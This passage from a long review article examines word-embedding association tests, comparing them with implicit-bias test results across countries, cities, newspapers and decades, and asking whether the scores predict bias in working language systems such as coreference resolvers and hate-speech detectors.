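The valence model explained 55% of the variation between IATs that used words but only 12% between those that used pictures. Bhatia and Walasek had to represent the picture tests by their category names, such as *Pepsi* and *Coke*. The model wrongly predicted a preference for Pepsi, probably because *coke* is also a name for cocaine and a kind of fuel. When they added words that participants had suggested for the picture tests, the model explained 32% of the variation across all the IATs, up from 26%.

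Bhatia and Walasek used the dataset's 11 self-report measures for each topic to check whether text matches implicit or explicit attitudes better. The model significantly predicted only three of the 11. It best predicted what participants believed about their culture's attitudes, explaining 13% of the variation. Participants' stated preferences alone explained 24% of the variation in the IAT averages, and adding the model's predictions raised this to 41%. The model also predicted IAT results better for topics on which participants felt cultural pressure to think a certain way.

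Stated preferences predicted the IAT averages almost as well as the model did (24% against 26%), so Bhatia and Walasek go too far in concluding that language "uniquely tracks implicit biases". But the rise to 41% shows that text contains information about IAT results that people's stated preferences don't.

None of this shows the direction of influence. Cultural pressure might affect participants through what they read, or it might affect writers and participants separately. The analysis also concerns averages for whole topics, so it does not show that text can predict which individuals will score high.

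### Comparing countries and languages

If language influences bias, speakers of languages with stronger gender associations should have stronger biases. Lewis and Lupyan tested this with the IAT that pairs men and women with career and family. They averaged results from 657,335 people in 39 countries by country, after adjusting for age, gender and block order. They then calculated a WEAT effect size for each country's main language, using vectors trained on Wikipedia or subtitles in that language. Native speakers translated the word lists for all but one of the languages. The lists used words like *man* and *woman* because first names have no direct translations.

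Languages with stronger associations tended to have speakers with higher IAT scores. The correlation was 0.48 across 25 languages with the Wikipedia vectors and 0.50 across 20 languages with the subtitle vectors. These estimates are imprecise because the samples include so few languages. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.11 to 0.74 for Wikipedia and from 0.08 to 0.77 for subtitles.

The correlations with explicit answers to questions about men, women, career and family were 0.34 for Wikipedia and −0.08 for subtitles, and neither was significant. Lewis and Lupyan acknowledge that their explicit measure, which used only two questions, may have been too coarse.

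Average IAT scores also varied little between countries, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with about 0.36 for individual D scores. A correlation across countries concerns only this small part of the variation, and it can't detect an influence that is equally strong in every language.

Several other features of countries could explain the link between Wikipedia text and IAT scores. Countries with older populations had higher IAT scores, even after adjusting for each participant's own age, and this correlation (0.61 across the 25 languages) was stronger than the one between Wikipedia text and IAT scores (0.48). But population age was only weakly correlated with the strength of the associations in Wikipedia text (0.25). The published correlations imply that holding population age constant would reduce the 0.48 correlation only to about 0.43.

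Wealth is another possible explanation, since languages of richer countries had stronger associations between men and careers (0.58). Related languages also aren't independent tests. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, for example, have a common ancestor, and their speakers share much history.

All participants took the IAT in English, whatever their first language. Lewis and Lupyan argue that this makes their result conservative, because it should weaken any effect of the local language. The participants had also chosen to visit an American psychology website. They could all read English, and many had probably read a good deal of it.

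To reduce such problems, Lewis and Lupyan preregistered a second comparison, recording their hypothesis and method before running the analysis. It used 27,045 British and American participants and 31 IATs from the same dataset as Bhatia and Walasek's study, so no translation was necessary. Participants from the country whose text had the stronger association tended to have the stronger association too. The correlation between the text differences and the participant differences was 0.30. With only 31 topics, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance, although the preregistered statistical model gave stronger evidence (t = −2.88).

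Lewis and Lupyan also looked for evidence of the direction of causation in the structure of languages. Some languages have separate words for men and women in the same job, such as *waiter* and *waitress*, while others use one word for both. These forms change slowly and do not depend on what a writer is arguing. A Spanish article that encourages men to become nurses still has to use a masculine or feminine word for *nurse*, whereas Finnish has one word for both. Speakers of languages with more separate forms had higher IAT scores (a correlation of 0.57). Lewis and Lupyan argue that this is hard to explain if language only reflects existing stereotypes.

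The argument has some force, but people change job titles for social reasons, so separate forms may reflect older norms. Grammatical gender is more fixed than job titles, and IAT scores did not differ reliably between the 12 languages with it and the 13 without it.

In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, Lupyan said that the persistence of the correlation under various controls suggests a causal influence, while Lewis stressed the need for longitudinal studies and experiments. The evidence so far supports Lewis's caution, because it makes an influence of language more plausible but does not exclude the other two explanations.

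### Racial bias and the frequency of names

Comparing cities within one country avoids translation. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) collected 1.12 billion Twitter posts from 214 metropolitan areas of the United States. Most areas had too little text to train a good embedding from scratch, so the researchers trained one word2vec model on a mixture of posts from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 posts from each area. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the WEAT scores to reduce random variation.

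The WEAT combined Caliskan and colleagues' lists of European American and African American names and of pleasant and unpleasant words. The researchers compared each area's score with five measures of racial bias or inequality: average race IAT results, average differences in self-reported warmth towards White and Black Americans, survey measures of racial resentment and of White respondents' opposition to affirmative action, and residential segregation.

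The table gives the WEAT score's standardised coefficient, which equals a correlation in the first column. The other columns each adjust for different factors. The standard controls were poverty, population size and density, education, rural households and region.

| Local measure | No controls | Black share of population | Standard controls | Black share of names in posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
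| IAT | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Self-reported warmth | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The WEAT score was significantly related to all five measures, with or without the standard controls, but three of the relationships had the wrong sign. Areas with more anti-Black bias according to the WEAT had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation. A researcher who had compared the WEAT only with the IAT might have reported a successful validation.

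In the last column, van Loon and colleagues adjusted for how often African American names appeared in each area's posts, as a share of all the names in the test. None of the five relationships remained significant. They conclude that the WEAT score was a noisy measure of how rare African American names were.

They attribute this to how embeddings treat word frequency. Pleasant words are more common in English than unpleasant ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. If people in two cities wrote about Jamal in exactly the same way, but the name was much rarer in one city, its vector there might lie closer to the unpleasant words simply because those words are also less common. Giving each area the same number of posts does not prevent this, because the names still make up different shares of those posts. The experiments on shuffled text found the same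 kind of error for gender.

Differences in the Black population of each area can explain why the signs differed. Black names were more common where more Black Americans lived, so the WEAT showed less bias in those areas. The IAT averages included everyone who took the test there, and Black participants have a weaker average preference for White people, so these averages would also tend to be lower there. The two measures could then agree even if neither reflected how local White residents felt. Resentment and segregation tended to be higher in the same areas, which would produce the negative signs.

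The loss of significance is less informative for segregation, where the coefficient was −0.12 with each of the three sets of controls. Controlling for name frequency did not reduce that estimate further, and the loss of significance may reflect lower precision. The study also used only one training method, and its first model was trained on only about a million short posts, so the size of the problem could differ elsewhere. But the signs of the coefficients alone are enough to show that these WEAT scores did not straightforwardly measure local racism.

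This is the most serious evidence against using the WEAT to compare places, because the ordinary controls would not have revealed the problem. Word frequency could also explain part of the differences Lewis and Lupyan found between languages, if male words outnumber female words by more in some languages than in others. Researchers can check this by counting how often the words in each test occur and adjusting for the counts, as van Loon and colleagues recommend.

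### Readers of two newspapers

People in the same country also read different things. Lynott and colleagues preregistered a study of readers of two British newspapers, the *Daily Mail*, usually hostile to immigration, and the *Guardian*, usually favourable. They measured associations by searching each paper's website and counting the pages that contained both an immigration word and a positive or negative word. This method is simpler than a WEAT. It uses no vectors, so it misses indirect links between words.

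The researchers used the counts to choose the words for an immigration IAT. They picked negative words that appeared with words such as *migrant* and *refugee* more often in the *Mail* than in the *Guardian*, and positive words for which the reverse was true. Of the 209 people who completed the study, 160 remained after exclusions for technical faults, a failed attention check or poor data.

| Readers | Number (*Mail*, *Guardian*) | Mean D (*Mail*, *Guardian*) | Cohen's *d* | p |
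|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who preferred the paper | 76, 84 | 0.91, 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.062 |
| Those who read it at least weekly | 68, 69 | 0.91, 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.013 |
| Weekly readers who never read the other paper | 29, 29 | 0.89, 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.044 |

The main comparison narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, but Lynott and colleagues still report in their summary that *Mail* readers had the larger bias. They had predicted the direction, and a one-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.03, but they had not registered that test in advance. They had registered the possibility of a larger difference among people who relied mainly on one paper, which makes the last two rows more credible than an unplanned analysis. Those rows still come from smaller groups, and the researchers estimate that a study would need at least 352 people to reliably detect an effect the size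 of the main one.

A larger difference among regular readers could mean that reading a newspaper strengthens its associations, or that people with stronger views more often read the paper that agrees with them. Readers of the two papers differed much more in whether they thought immigration was too high (*d* = 1.04) than in their IAT scores, so many of them may have chosen a paper that suited their opinions. Lynott and colleagues point out that both processes could operate together.

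Both groups may also have scored high partly because the negative words included *illegal* and *invasion*, which belong to the debate about immigration and could be easier to sort with *migrant* whatever the participant's own view. Because the study compares only two newspapers, it can't show whether larger differences in text are associated with larger differences in bias.

### Changes over decades

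Researchers can follow associations over a much longer period with old books than with any psychological test. Durrheim and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Nikhil Garg and colleagues that compared embeddings of books from different decades with women's employment. Changes in women's share of occupations between 1910 and 1990 explained 24% of the variation in the gender associations of those occupations. This makes it plausible that the real division of work biases both text and people, which is Greenwald's third explanation.

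Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, studied 14 social groups in about 850 billion words of English-language books from 1800 to 1999. They calculated the average cosine similarity between a list of names for each group and each of about 600 traits, rather than running WEATs. To find the traits most typical of a group, they subtracted each trait's similarity to a comparison group. For example, they compared Black people with White people, and fat people with thin people. They repeated the analysis on a smaller, more balanced collection of American texts and found similar results.

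On average, only 34% of a group's ten most typical traits were still in its top ten a decade later. Yet for nine of the 14 groups, the average pleasantness of the top traits showed no significant trend over 200 years. For example, the top traits for Black people included *lonely* in 1800 and *untidy* in 1950, both negative. Across all the traits, a group's similarity scores in 1800 and 1990 correlated at 0.52 on average.

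Surveys of Princeton students show much more change. In 1933, 75% of students chose *lazy* as one of the traits most typical of Black Americans, but only 11% did so in the 2000s. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that the students had become more reluctant to report negative stereotypes, while books continued to reflect them.

That may be part of the explanation, but the subjects of books matter too. *Slave* was consistently among the words associated with Black people, and a history that condemns slavery strengthens that association as much as one that defends it. *Patient* was among the traits associated with fat people in the twentieth century, probably because medical books discuss patients with obesity. The pleasantness ratings also come from modern readers, who may judge some words differently from readers in 1800.

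Charlesworth and colleagues compare the long-term patterns in books with psychological tests from 2007 to 2020. In the tests, racial attitudes became less biased and the stereotype linking men with science and women with the arts weakened, while attitudes to age and body weight changed little. The books match the tests in one respect, because descriptions of racial and national groups were less stable than those of the other groups.

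The books and the tests disagree on gender and weight. Descriptions of men and women were the most stable in the books, but the gender stereotype weakened in the tests. Descriptions of fat people changed from *jolly* and *generous* to *immature* and *negligent*, but recent attitudes to weight were stable. Some of this disagreement may come from comparing whole descriptions of a group in the books with a single association in the tests. Durrheim and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jason Jones and colleagues, which found that the specific links between gender and career, family, science and the arts weakened in books between 1800 and 1990.

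Frequency is also a concern in comparisons over time, because the names of groups become more or less common. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* (2024) applies word2vec to an established list of 93 stigmatised groups and conditions, and includes only words that occur at least 500 times. This threshold removes the least reliable vectors but leaves large differences in frequency among the remaining words.

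Greenwald's proposal requires text and IAT results from the same years. A researcher would first predict each year's average IAT score from earlier IAT scores, then check whether adding earlier text improves the prediction. Reversing the analysis would test whether earlier IAT scores improve predictions of later text. The books in the 2022 study end in 1999, eight years before the psychological data begin, so they cannot be used for either test. Kellogg Insight's *How Have Social Stereotypes Changed Over the Last Century* describes a later study by Charlesworth and colleagues that covers 115 years of text and adds the *New York Times* and Common Crawl. Its text continues to 2015, overlapping the IAT data by about nine years.

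Knowing whether text or people's associations changed first would not fully establish whether one caused the other. A political movement might change newspapers within months and people's associations over several years, so text would change first without causing the change in people. Books, by contrast, could take a long time to reflect a change in their authors' attitudes, because they may be written years before publication.

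### Words that keep bad company

Most words that appear in unpleasant contexts also refer to unpleasant things, so it is hard to tell whether people react to the contexts or to the things. Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, looked for exceptions. People rate the verb *cause* as neutral, but in American English the nouns that most often follow it include *death*, *problems*, *damage* and *pain*. *Restore* is also close to neutral, but the words that most often accompany it include *order*, *confidence* and *health*.

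Hauser and Schwarz chose four verbs that appear mostly with unpleasant words (*cause*, *commit*, *ease* and *peddle*) and four that appear mostly with pleasant ones (*gain*, *guarantee*, *restore* and *provide*). They confirmed the difference by using word2vec vectors to calculate the verbs' average cosines with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from the 1998 IAT paper. As controls, they used eight other verbs with matching ratings that don't appear mostly with either kind of word.

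They could not use an IAT, because the verbs did not form two clear categories. Instead, they used evaluative priming. A verb appeared on a screen for a fifth of a second, and the student then sorted a second item as positive or negative. If the verb had unpleasant associations, the student should sort negative items faster and positive ones more slowly. In the first experiment, 78 students sorted words such as *joy* and *greed*. In the second, 89 students sorted pictures of things such as puppies and snakes.

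The table gives the average delay when the verb and the item did not match, calculated from the published response times.

| Type of verb | Delay with words (milliseconds) | Delay with pictures (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Openly pleasant or unpleasant, such as *comfort* and *hate* | practice trials only | 45.5 |
| Rated neutral, with pleasant or unpleasant companions | 21 | 41.5 |
| Rated neutral, without such companions | −12.5 | 2.5 |

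With pictures, neutral verbs that usually appear near pleasant words or near unpleasant ones had nearly as large an effect as openly pleasant and unpleasant verbs. The control verbs had no such effect, and slightly reversed it when words replaced the pictures. This is good evidence that implicit responses can follow a word's typical contexts even when people do not openly judge the word as good or bad. The result also makes it less likely, at least for these verbs, that text and implicit responses match because conscious beliefs shape both.

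People welcome relief and write about easing pain, so *ease* appears with unpleasant words even though its own meaning is not unpleasant. A negative response to *ease* would therefore not reflect a dislike of easing things. However, the published results combine the four verbs, so they do not show whether *ease* had the effect by itself.

With only four verbs of each kind, one or two unusual words could strongly influence the results, and significance tests across students do not rule this out. The pleasantness ratings also came from different people. More fundamentally, Hauser and Schwarz acknowledge that they did not change the verbs' contexts. People might already have had faint negative associations with *cause* and used it accordingly.

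Other experiments do change what people see. Hauser and Schwarz cite a 1994 study by Jan De Houwer and colleagues in which people came to like neutral words better after the words repeatedly appeared with positive words, too briefly for anyone to notice. Lynott and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Florian Arendt had people read news reports about foreign criminals. Emotional reports briefly strengthened the association between foreigners and crime, but unemotional ones did not.

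Because the researchers controlled the exposure, these results support a causal effect of word pairings and news reports, but they do not show that years of ordinary reading produced the biases the IAT measures. If Arendt's two kinds of report mention foreigners and crime equally often, WEAT scores could be much the same for embeddings trained on either kind, although only one kind affected readers.

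Another way to separate language from other influences is to test bilingual people in both of their languages. Shai Danziger and Robert Ward did this in 2010 with Arab Israelis who took an IAT about Arabs and Jews. As Lynott and colleagues report, the participants' associations favoured Arabs less when they took the test in Hebrew than in Arabic. Differences in upbringing or personal experience cannot easily explain this, because the same people took both versions. The word statistics of the two languages might explain it, but Hebrew could also bring to mind different people and situations than Arabic does. A WEAT on Hebrew and Arabic text would not separate these two explanations.

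## Whether WEAT scores predict what language systems do

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used the ten original WEATs to show that text contains human-like associations, and a score only has to be clearly above zero to show this. Other researchers soon used the same scores to rank embeddings and to judge whether a treatment had made an embedding fairer. These uses are valid only if a higher score means more bias and an embedding with a lower score gives fairer results in the programs that use it.

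Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that the WEAT went from "indicator" to "predictor" by a "somewhat muddy logical journey". They counted 34 papers published at computational linguistics and fairness conferences since January 2020 that used the WEAT or its version for sentences. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) still interprets a larger effect size as a more biased embedding, as does *BhashaKritika* (2025), which applies the WEAT to caste, religion and other topics in synthetic training text for Indian languages. The formula does not guarantee this, because strengthening one word's association can lower the effect size.

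The WEAT is an intrinsic measure because it examines a model's internal representations. An extrinsic measure compares how well a finished system works for different groups, such as whether a program that sorts job applications rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) warns against confusing this distinction with the one between implicit and explicit bias, which concerns how openly a system expresses bias. A veiled insult from a chatbot would be both implicit and extrinsic.

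### Removing the gender direction

Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) examined two methods of "debiasing" embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract the part of each vector that lies along a gender direction. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues train GloVe to concentrate most of the gender information in one coordinate of each vector, which users can then leave out.

Both methods' developers judged success by a word's projection on the difference between the vectors of *he* and *she*. If all vectors have length 1, this projection equals the WEAT's association score when A contains only *he* and B contains only *she*.

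That score can fall to zero while most of the pattern remains. Suppose, for example, that the first number of every vector stands for gender, and that *he* is (1, 0, 0) and *she* is (−1, 0, 0).

| | Before | After removing the first number |
|---|---|---|
| *nurse* | (−2, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 1) |
| *receptionist* | (−2, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| *captain* | (2, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Cosine of *nurse* and *receptionist* | 0.96 | 0.95 |
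| Cosine of *nurse* and *captain* | −0.07 | 0.32 |

Afterwards, all three jobs are equally close to *he* and *she*, but *nurse* is still much closer to *receptionist* than to *captain*.

Gonen and Goldberg found the same thing in real embeddings. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original projection, leaving out words that are gendered by definition, such as *queen*. A program then divided the 1,000 words into two clusters with no information about gender. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the gender of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate in both experiments.

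| | Subtraction method, before | Subtraction method, after | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correct guesses by the classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated the three gender WEATs. In two of them they replaced words such as *girl* and *her* with first names, because the debiasing methods handle words gendered by definition well. All three associations remained significant in both treated embeddings. An embedding could therefore show no significant association in a WEAT that uses *he* and *she* but still show one in a WEAT that uses *John* and *Amy*. Gonen and Goldberg published only p-values for these tests, which do not show how much the associations had weakened.

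Some of the remaining pattern may reflect subject matter more than stereotypes. The most female words included *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and the most male ones included *training camp* and *journeyman*, so the clusters may partly separate clothing and family from sport. The pattern could still cause harm, because a program that learns from past hiring decisions could use such words to favour men without processing a pronoun. Gonen and Goldberg raised this possibility but did not test such a program.

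Their experiments show how an indicator can stop working once people try to lower it. In an untreated embedding, *nurse* is close to *she* because the two words share many contexts, and *nurse* shares many of the same contexts with *receptionist* and *caregiver*, so its closeness to *she* is a good sign of the wider pattern. The treatment changes that one relationship but leaves most of the others alone, so the score is no longer good evidence about them. *DEBIE* (Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit for measuring and treating bias that reports clustering and classifier accuracy as well as WEAT scores.

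### Comparing scores with working systems

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues directly tested whether WEAT scores are linked to how language systems behave. They trained an embedding, calculated its WEAT score, built a language system on it and measured how unequally the system performed. They then made the embedding more or less biased and repeated the measurements until they had enough results to calculate a correlation.

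They changed the embeddings in two ways. Dataset balancing changes the text before training. To reduce bias, it removes some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one about a woman who is a talented housekeeper, and to increase bias it removes some that contradict the stereotype. The researchers never removed more than 5% of the text. Attract-Repel changes the finished vectors. To reduce bias, it moves *she* away from *housekeeper* and towards *analyst*, and to increase bias it does the reverse. Unlike the methods that Gonen and Goldberg criticised, both change which words cluster together.

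One of the two tasks was coreference resolution, working out who a pronoun refers to. The researchers used WinoBias, a set of test sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Each sentence has a counterpart with the other pronoun, here *she*, and the right answer is the physician either way. A system that does better with *he* is relying on a stereotype.

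The other task was detecting hate speech on Twitter. In English, the researchers labelled ten thousand test tweets by hand, then compared performance on tweets aimed at men and at women. In Spanish, they examined hate speech against women and against migrants, using the rebuilt Spanish word lists. They left out Spanish coreference because the grammatical gender of the job titles would reveal the answers.

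For both tasks they measured gaps between groups in precision and recall. In hate speech detection, precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, so a system with low precision censors harmless tweets. Recall is the share of hateful tweets that the system flags, so a system with low recall misses abuse.

The table summarises the correlations between WEAT scores and these gaps.

| Task | word2vec | fastText |
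|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate and positive for precision and recall | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate and negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall, with dataset balancing only |

The overall result for English hate speech obscures two opposite patterns in recall. The correlation between the WEAT score and the recall gap was moderately positive when the researchers used Attract-Repel and moderately negative when they used dataset balancing. A lower WEAT score could therefore go with a smaller or a larger gap, depending on the method used to lower it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify an embedding by its WEAT score alone.

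The training method also mattered. Before any treatment, the fastText system's precision was 10 percentage points higher for hate speech against men than against women, while the word2vec system's was 4 points lower. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that fastText's use of spelling fragments makes it less predictable. The vector for *childish*, for instance, depends on the fragments it shares with *child* and many other words, so changing one association can also change others.

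The Spanish results are weaker evidence because there were fewer data points, and the researchers think the one positive correlation is probably noise. The Spanish systems also detected hate speech against women better than other hate speech, so there was no disadvantage that a lower WEAT score could remove.

The title *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* overstates the paper's results, which show only that no correlation holds across all conditions. The clearest correlation appeared in coreference, where WinoBias and the WEATs both concern gender and work. There is much less reason to expect an association between women and family to affect how well a system recognises abuse of women. Psychologists have similarly disputed which correlations between the IAT and behaviour should count. Testing WEAT scores on loosely related tasks is still reasonable if people treat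 them as a general measure of fairness.

### Matching the words

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) tested whether the correlations had been weak because the two kinds of measure concerned different biases. It took the WEAT words from the same data used to evaluate the systems. For coreference, the target words were the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, and the attribute words were *he*, *him*, *she* and *her*. For hate speech, it used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find words typical of hateful or harmless tweets, of tweets about men or women, and of tweets in African American or white English.

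They used the same two methods of changing embeddings to produce 45 versions with different levels of bias. The table gives the range of correlations across word2vec and fastText and across gaps in precision, recall and F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

| System | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with the original lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
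| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

In coreference, matching the words produced a strong correlation, even with fastText. The original word lists produced almost none, even with word2vec, for which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found a moderate correlation. Their most encouraging result for the standard WEAT therefore did not replicate in a larger set of embeddings.

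The high correlations need careful interpretation because Katô and Miyao changed both the words used to alter the embeddings and the words used to score them. In the matched condition, they used the WinoBias words, expanded with similar words, for both purposes. In the other condition, they used expanded versions of the original WEAT lists. In the matched condition they therefore deliberately moved the job words towards or away from the pronouns, which affected both the WEAT score and the coreference system. The experiment shows that the system responds to those associations, but not how well a matched WEAT would rank embeddings that had not been altered in this way, whose levels of bias might differ much less.

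Even when the embeddings had a matched WEAT score of zero, the coreference systems had an F1 gap of around 0.1 in favour of stereotypical sentences. One likely reason is that the systems also learn from their own training examples, which a WEAT does not cover. Katô and Miyao advise against replacing WinoBias with the WEAT because people could then underestimate the bias.

Matching had much less effect for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful, so the meanings of single words are less useful to a system than in WinoBias. They also explain that F1 is a poor guide here because changes in precision and recall can partly cancel. If an embedding links African American English with hatefulness, a system should flag more tweets in that dialect, which lowers precision but raises recall.

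This reasoning predicts whether each correlation with precision or recall should be positive or negative. The researchers conclude that the results do not fit these predictions well because the correlations are small. With matched words, however, all eight correlations have the predicted sign. Only one is statistically significant, and the eight are not independent, because precision tends to fall when recall rises. The results are compatible with a real effect, but one far too weak to certify a system.

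Matching is also difficult in practice, because a developer has to know which associations a system will rely on to choose the right words. Katô and Miyao could find them because they already had test data for each task, but a developer with such data can test the system directly.

### Contextual models

Developers usually adapt a language model such as BERT to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of that task. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared bias measures across 19 models without first altering the models' bias. One of the intrinsic measures was the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), a version of the WEAT for words in sentences.

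For toxicity (rude or abusive language), correlations between CEAT and the extrinsic measures ranged from −0.12 to 0.41. Cao and colleagues then replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with words typical of toxic and non-toxic comments. Of the nine correlations, eight rose and one stayed the same. The largest increase, from 0.21 to 0.91, was for gender differences in the toxicity of text the models generated. Many of the other correlations were still not significant. Nobody had altered these models to make them more or less biased, so the increases support the case for matching independently of Katô and Miyao's experiment.

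Cao and colleagues measured bias by how much scores varied across groups, ignoring the direction of the differences, so two measures could correlate highly even if one showed a disadvantage for women and the other a disadvantage for men. The extrinsic measures, which assess a system's behaviour, also had problems. For example, raising a setting that makes GPT-2's text more varied increased the share of sentences classified as negative from 4.6% to 15.6%. A low correlation can therefore come from an unstable measure of behaviour as well as from a poor association test.

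Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, compared several intrinsic measures of bias with gender gaps in a task that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. They concluded that the measures were often incompatible and recommended avoiding those based on embeddings. But a WEAT variant that uses the vector of the word itself, instead of one for the whole sentence, was among the measures that correlated strongly with the gaps, and they also recommended that variant. With only five models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual level, so the comparison cannot settle which measures are best.

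A later master's thesis, Hosseinpour's *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models*, suggests that the timing of the test matters. Hosseinpour tested seven models before and after fine-tuning them to detect toxic comments. After fine-tuning, scores on the CEAT version of the career and family test corresponded to the difference in how often the models wrongly flagged harmless comments mentioning men and harmless comments mentioning women. With seven models and many comparisons, this could be a chance result. Still, testing the finished model would plausibly be more informative than testing the model it started from.

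### The influence of the task's own data

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, studied how much bias passes from a pre-trained model to a fine-tuned one. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments. For the occupations, their intrinsic measure was whether RoBERTa gave a higher probability to *she* or *he* in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". They did not use the WEAT.

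Across occupations, this preference correlated at 0.43 with the gender gap in the system's accuracy. In the toxicity task, negative associations with terms such as *gay* correlated at 0.59 with wrongly flagged comments. Taken alone, these figures would support using intrinsic measures as predictors.

Steed and colleagues then debiased the model before fine-tuning, which reduced its preference for one pronoun but hardly affected the accuracy gaps. The system was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Even a model with no pre-training, which started from random numbers, had nearly the same gaps across occupations after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.93). The gaps therefore came mostly from the biographies. The original correlation arose largely because web text and biographies reflect the same division of work between men and women. Greenwald's third explanation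 for the match between the WEAT and the IAT also proposes a common cause for both results.

Pre-training still mattered in some cases. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned terms such as *gay* from the fine-tuning data, the pre-trained model kept almost the same pattern of errors, while a model without pre-training did not. A model can rely on what it learned in pre-training if the fine-tuning data lacks examples. Balancing the number of male and female biographies in each occupation also made little difference, so the biographies must differ in more than number.

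Other studies find more transfer. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, by Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, explored reducing bias by fine-tuning a model before it is adapted to later tasks, and Steed and colleagues cite the results as evidence that this can help. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure for a model's original bias and for its behaviour after receiving instructions, and found that biases can carry over. Using one measure avoids comparing two different kinds of score, but the result does not show that a WEAT would detect the bias that transfers. By contrast, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that associations between social groups and status did not reliably predict biased decisions.

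These findings contradict each other less than their titles suggest. How much an association affects a system depends on the task, the training examples and later adjustments, and a single WEAT score measures none of these.

### Describing text and judging systems

Defenders of the WEAT can reply that Caliskan and colleagues designed it to reveal associations in text, so its failure to predict a hate speech detector's errors does not show that it fails at that purpose. The critics largely agree. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call intrinsic measures such as the WEAT good descriptive tools for social science and for studying bias in human writing, and advise against them only for measuring bias in models.

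The defence is sound within limits, but the claim that the WEAT describes text also needs evidence. When van Loon and colleagues compared American cities, the WEAT seemed to measure how rare African American names were in each city's posts, which is a failure of description too. The defence also doesn't cover Caliskan and colleagues' own interest in the embeddings that developers were putting into products.

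Some recent work makes more limited use of association scores. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) audits embedding models for job recommendation and treats association bias as one of several ways to assess fairness. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) first tests how chat models behave in recruitment, then reports WEAT effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 for job advertisements in two separate embedding models. It presents these scores as indirect support and does not use them to explain the chat models' behaviour. An employer choosing between two such systems would learn more by giving each the same résumés under different names, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with human recruiters, than by comparing their WEAT scores.

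## Association tests for sentence encoders and chat models

The WEAT needs a fixed vector for each word. Contextual models such as BERT do not provide one, and companies that sell chat models rarely give researchers access to the vectors inside them, so researchers had to find other things to measure. Most of their tests keep the IAT's word lists, but few bring back the conflict between its two pairings.

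### Sentence templates

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, applied the WEAT to sentence encoders, programs that turn a sentence into one vector. They put each word from the original lists into short sentences such as "This is Katie" and compared the sentences' vectors by cosine similarity. Apart from the inserted word, the sentences had little meaning, so that word was supposed to account for most of the difference between vectors.

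The table gives the effect sizes for the sentence versions of three tests. The first column is for averaged GloVe vectors, and the others are for contextual models that were new at the time.

| Test | Averaged GloVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European American and African American names, pleasantness | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
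| Male and female names, career and family | 1.74 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

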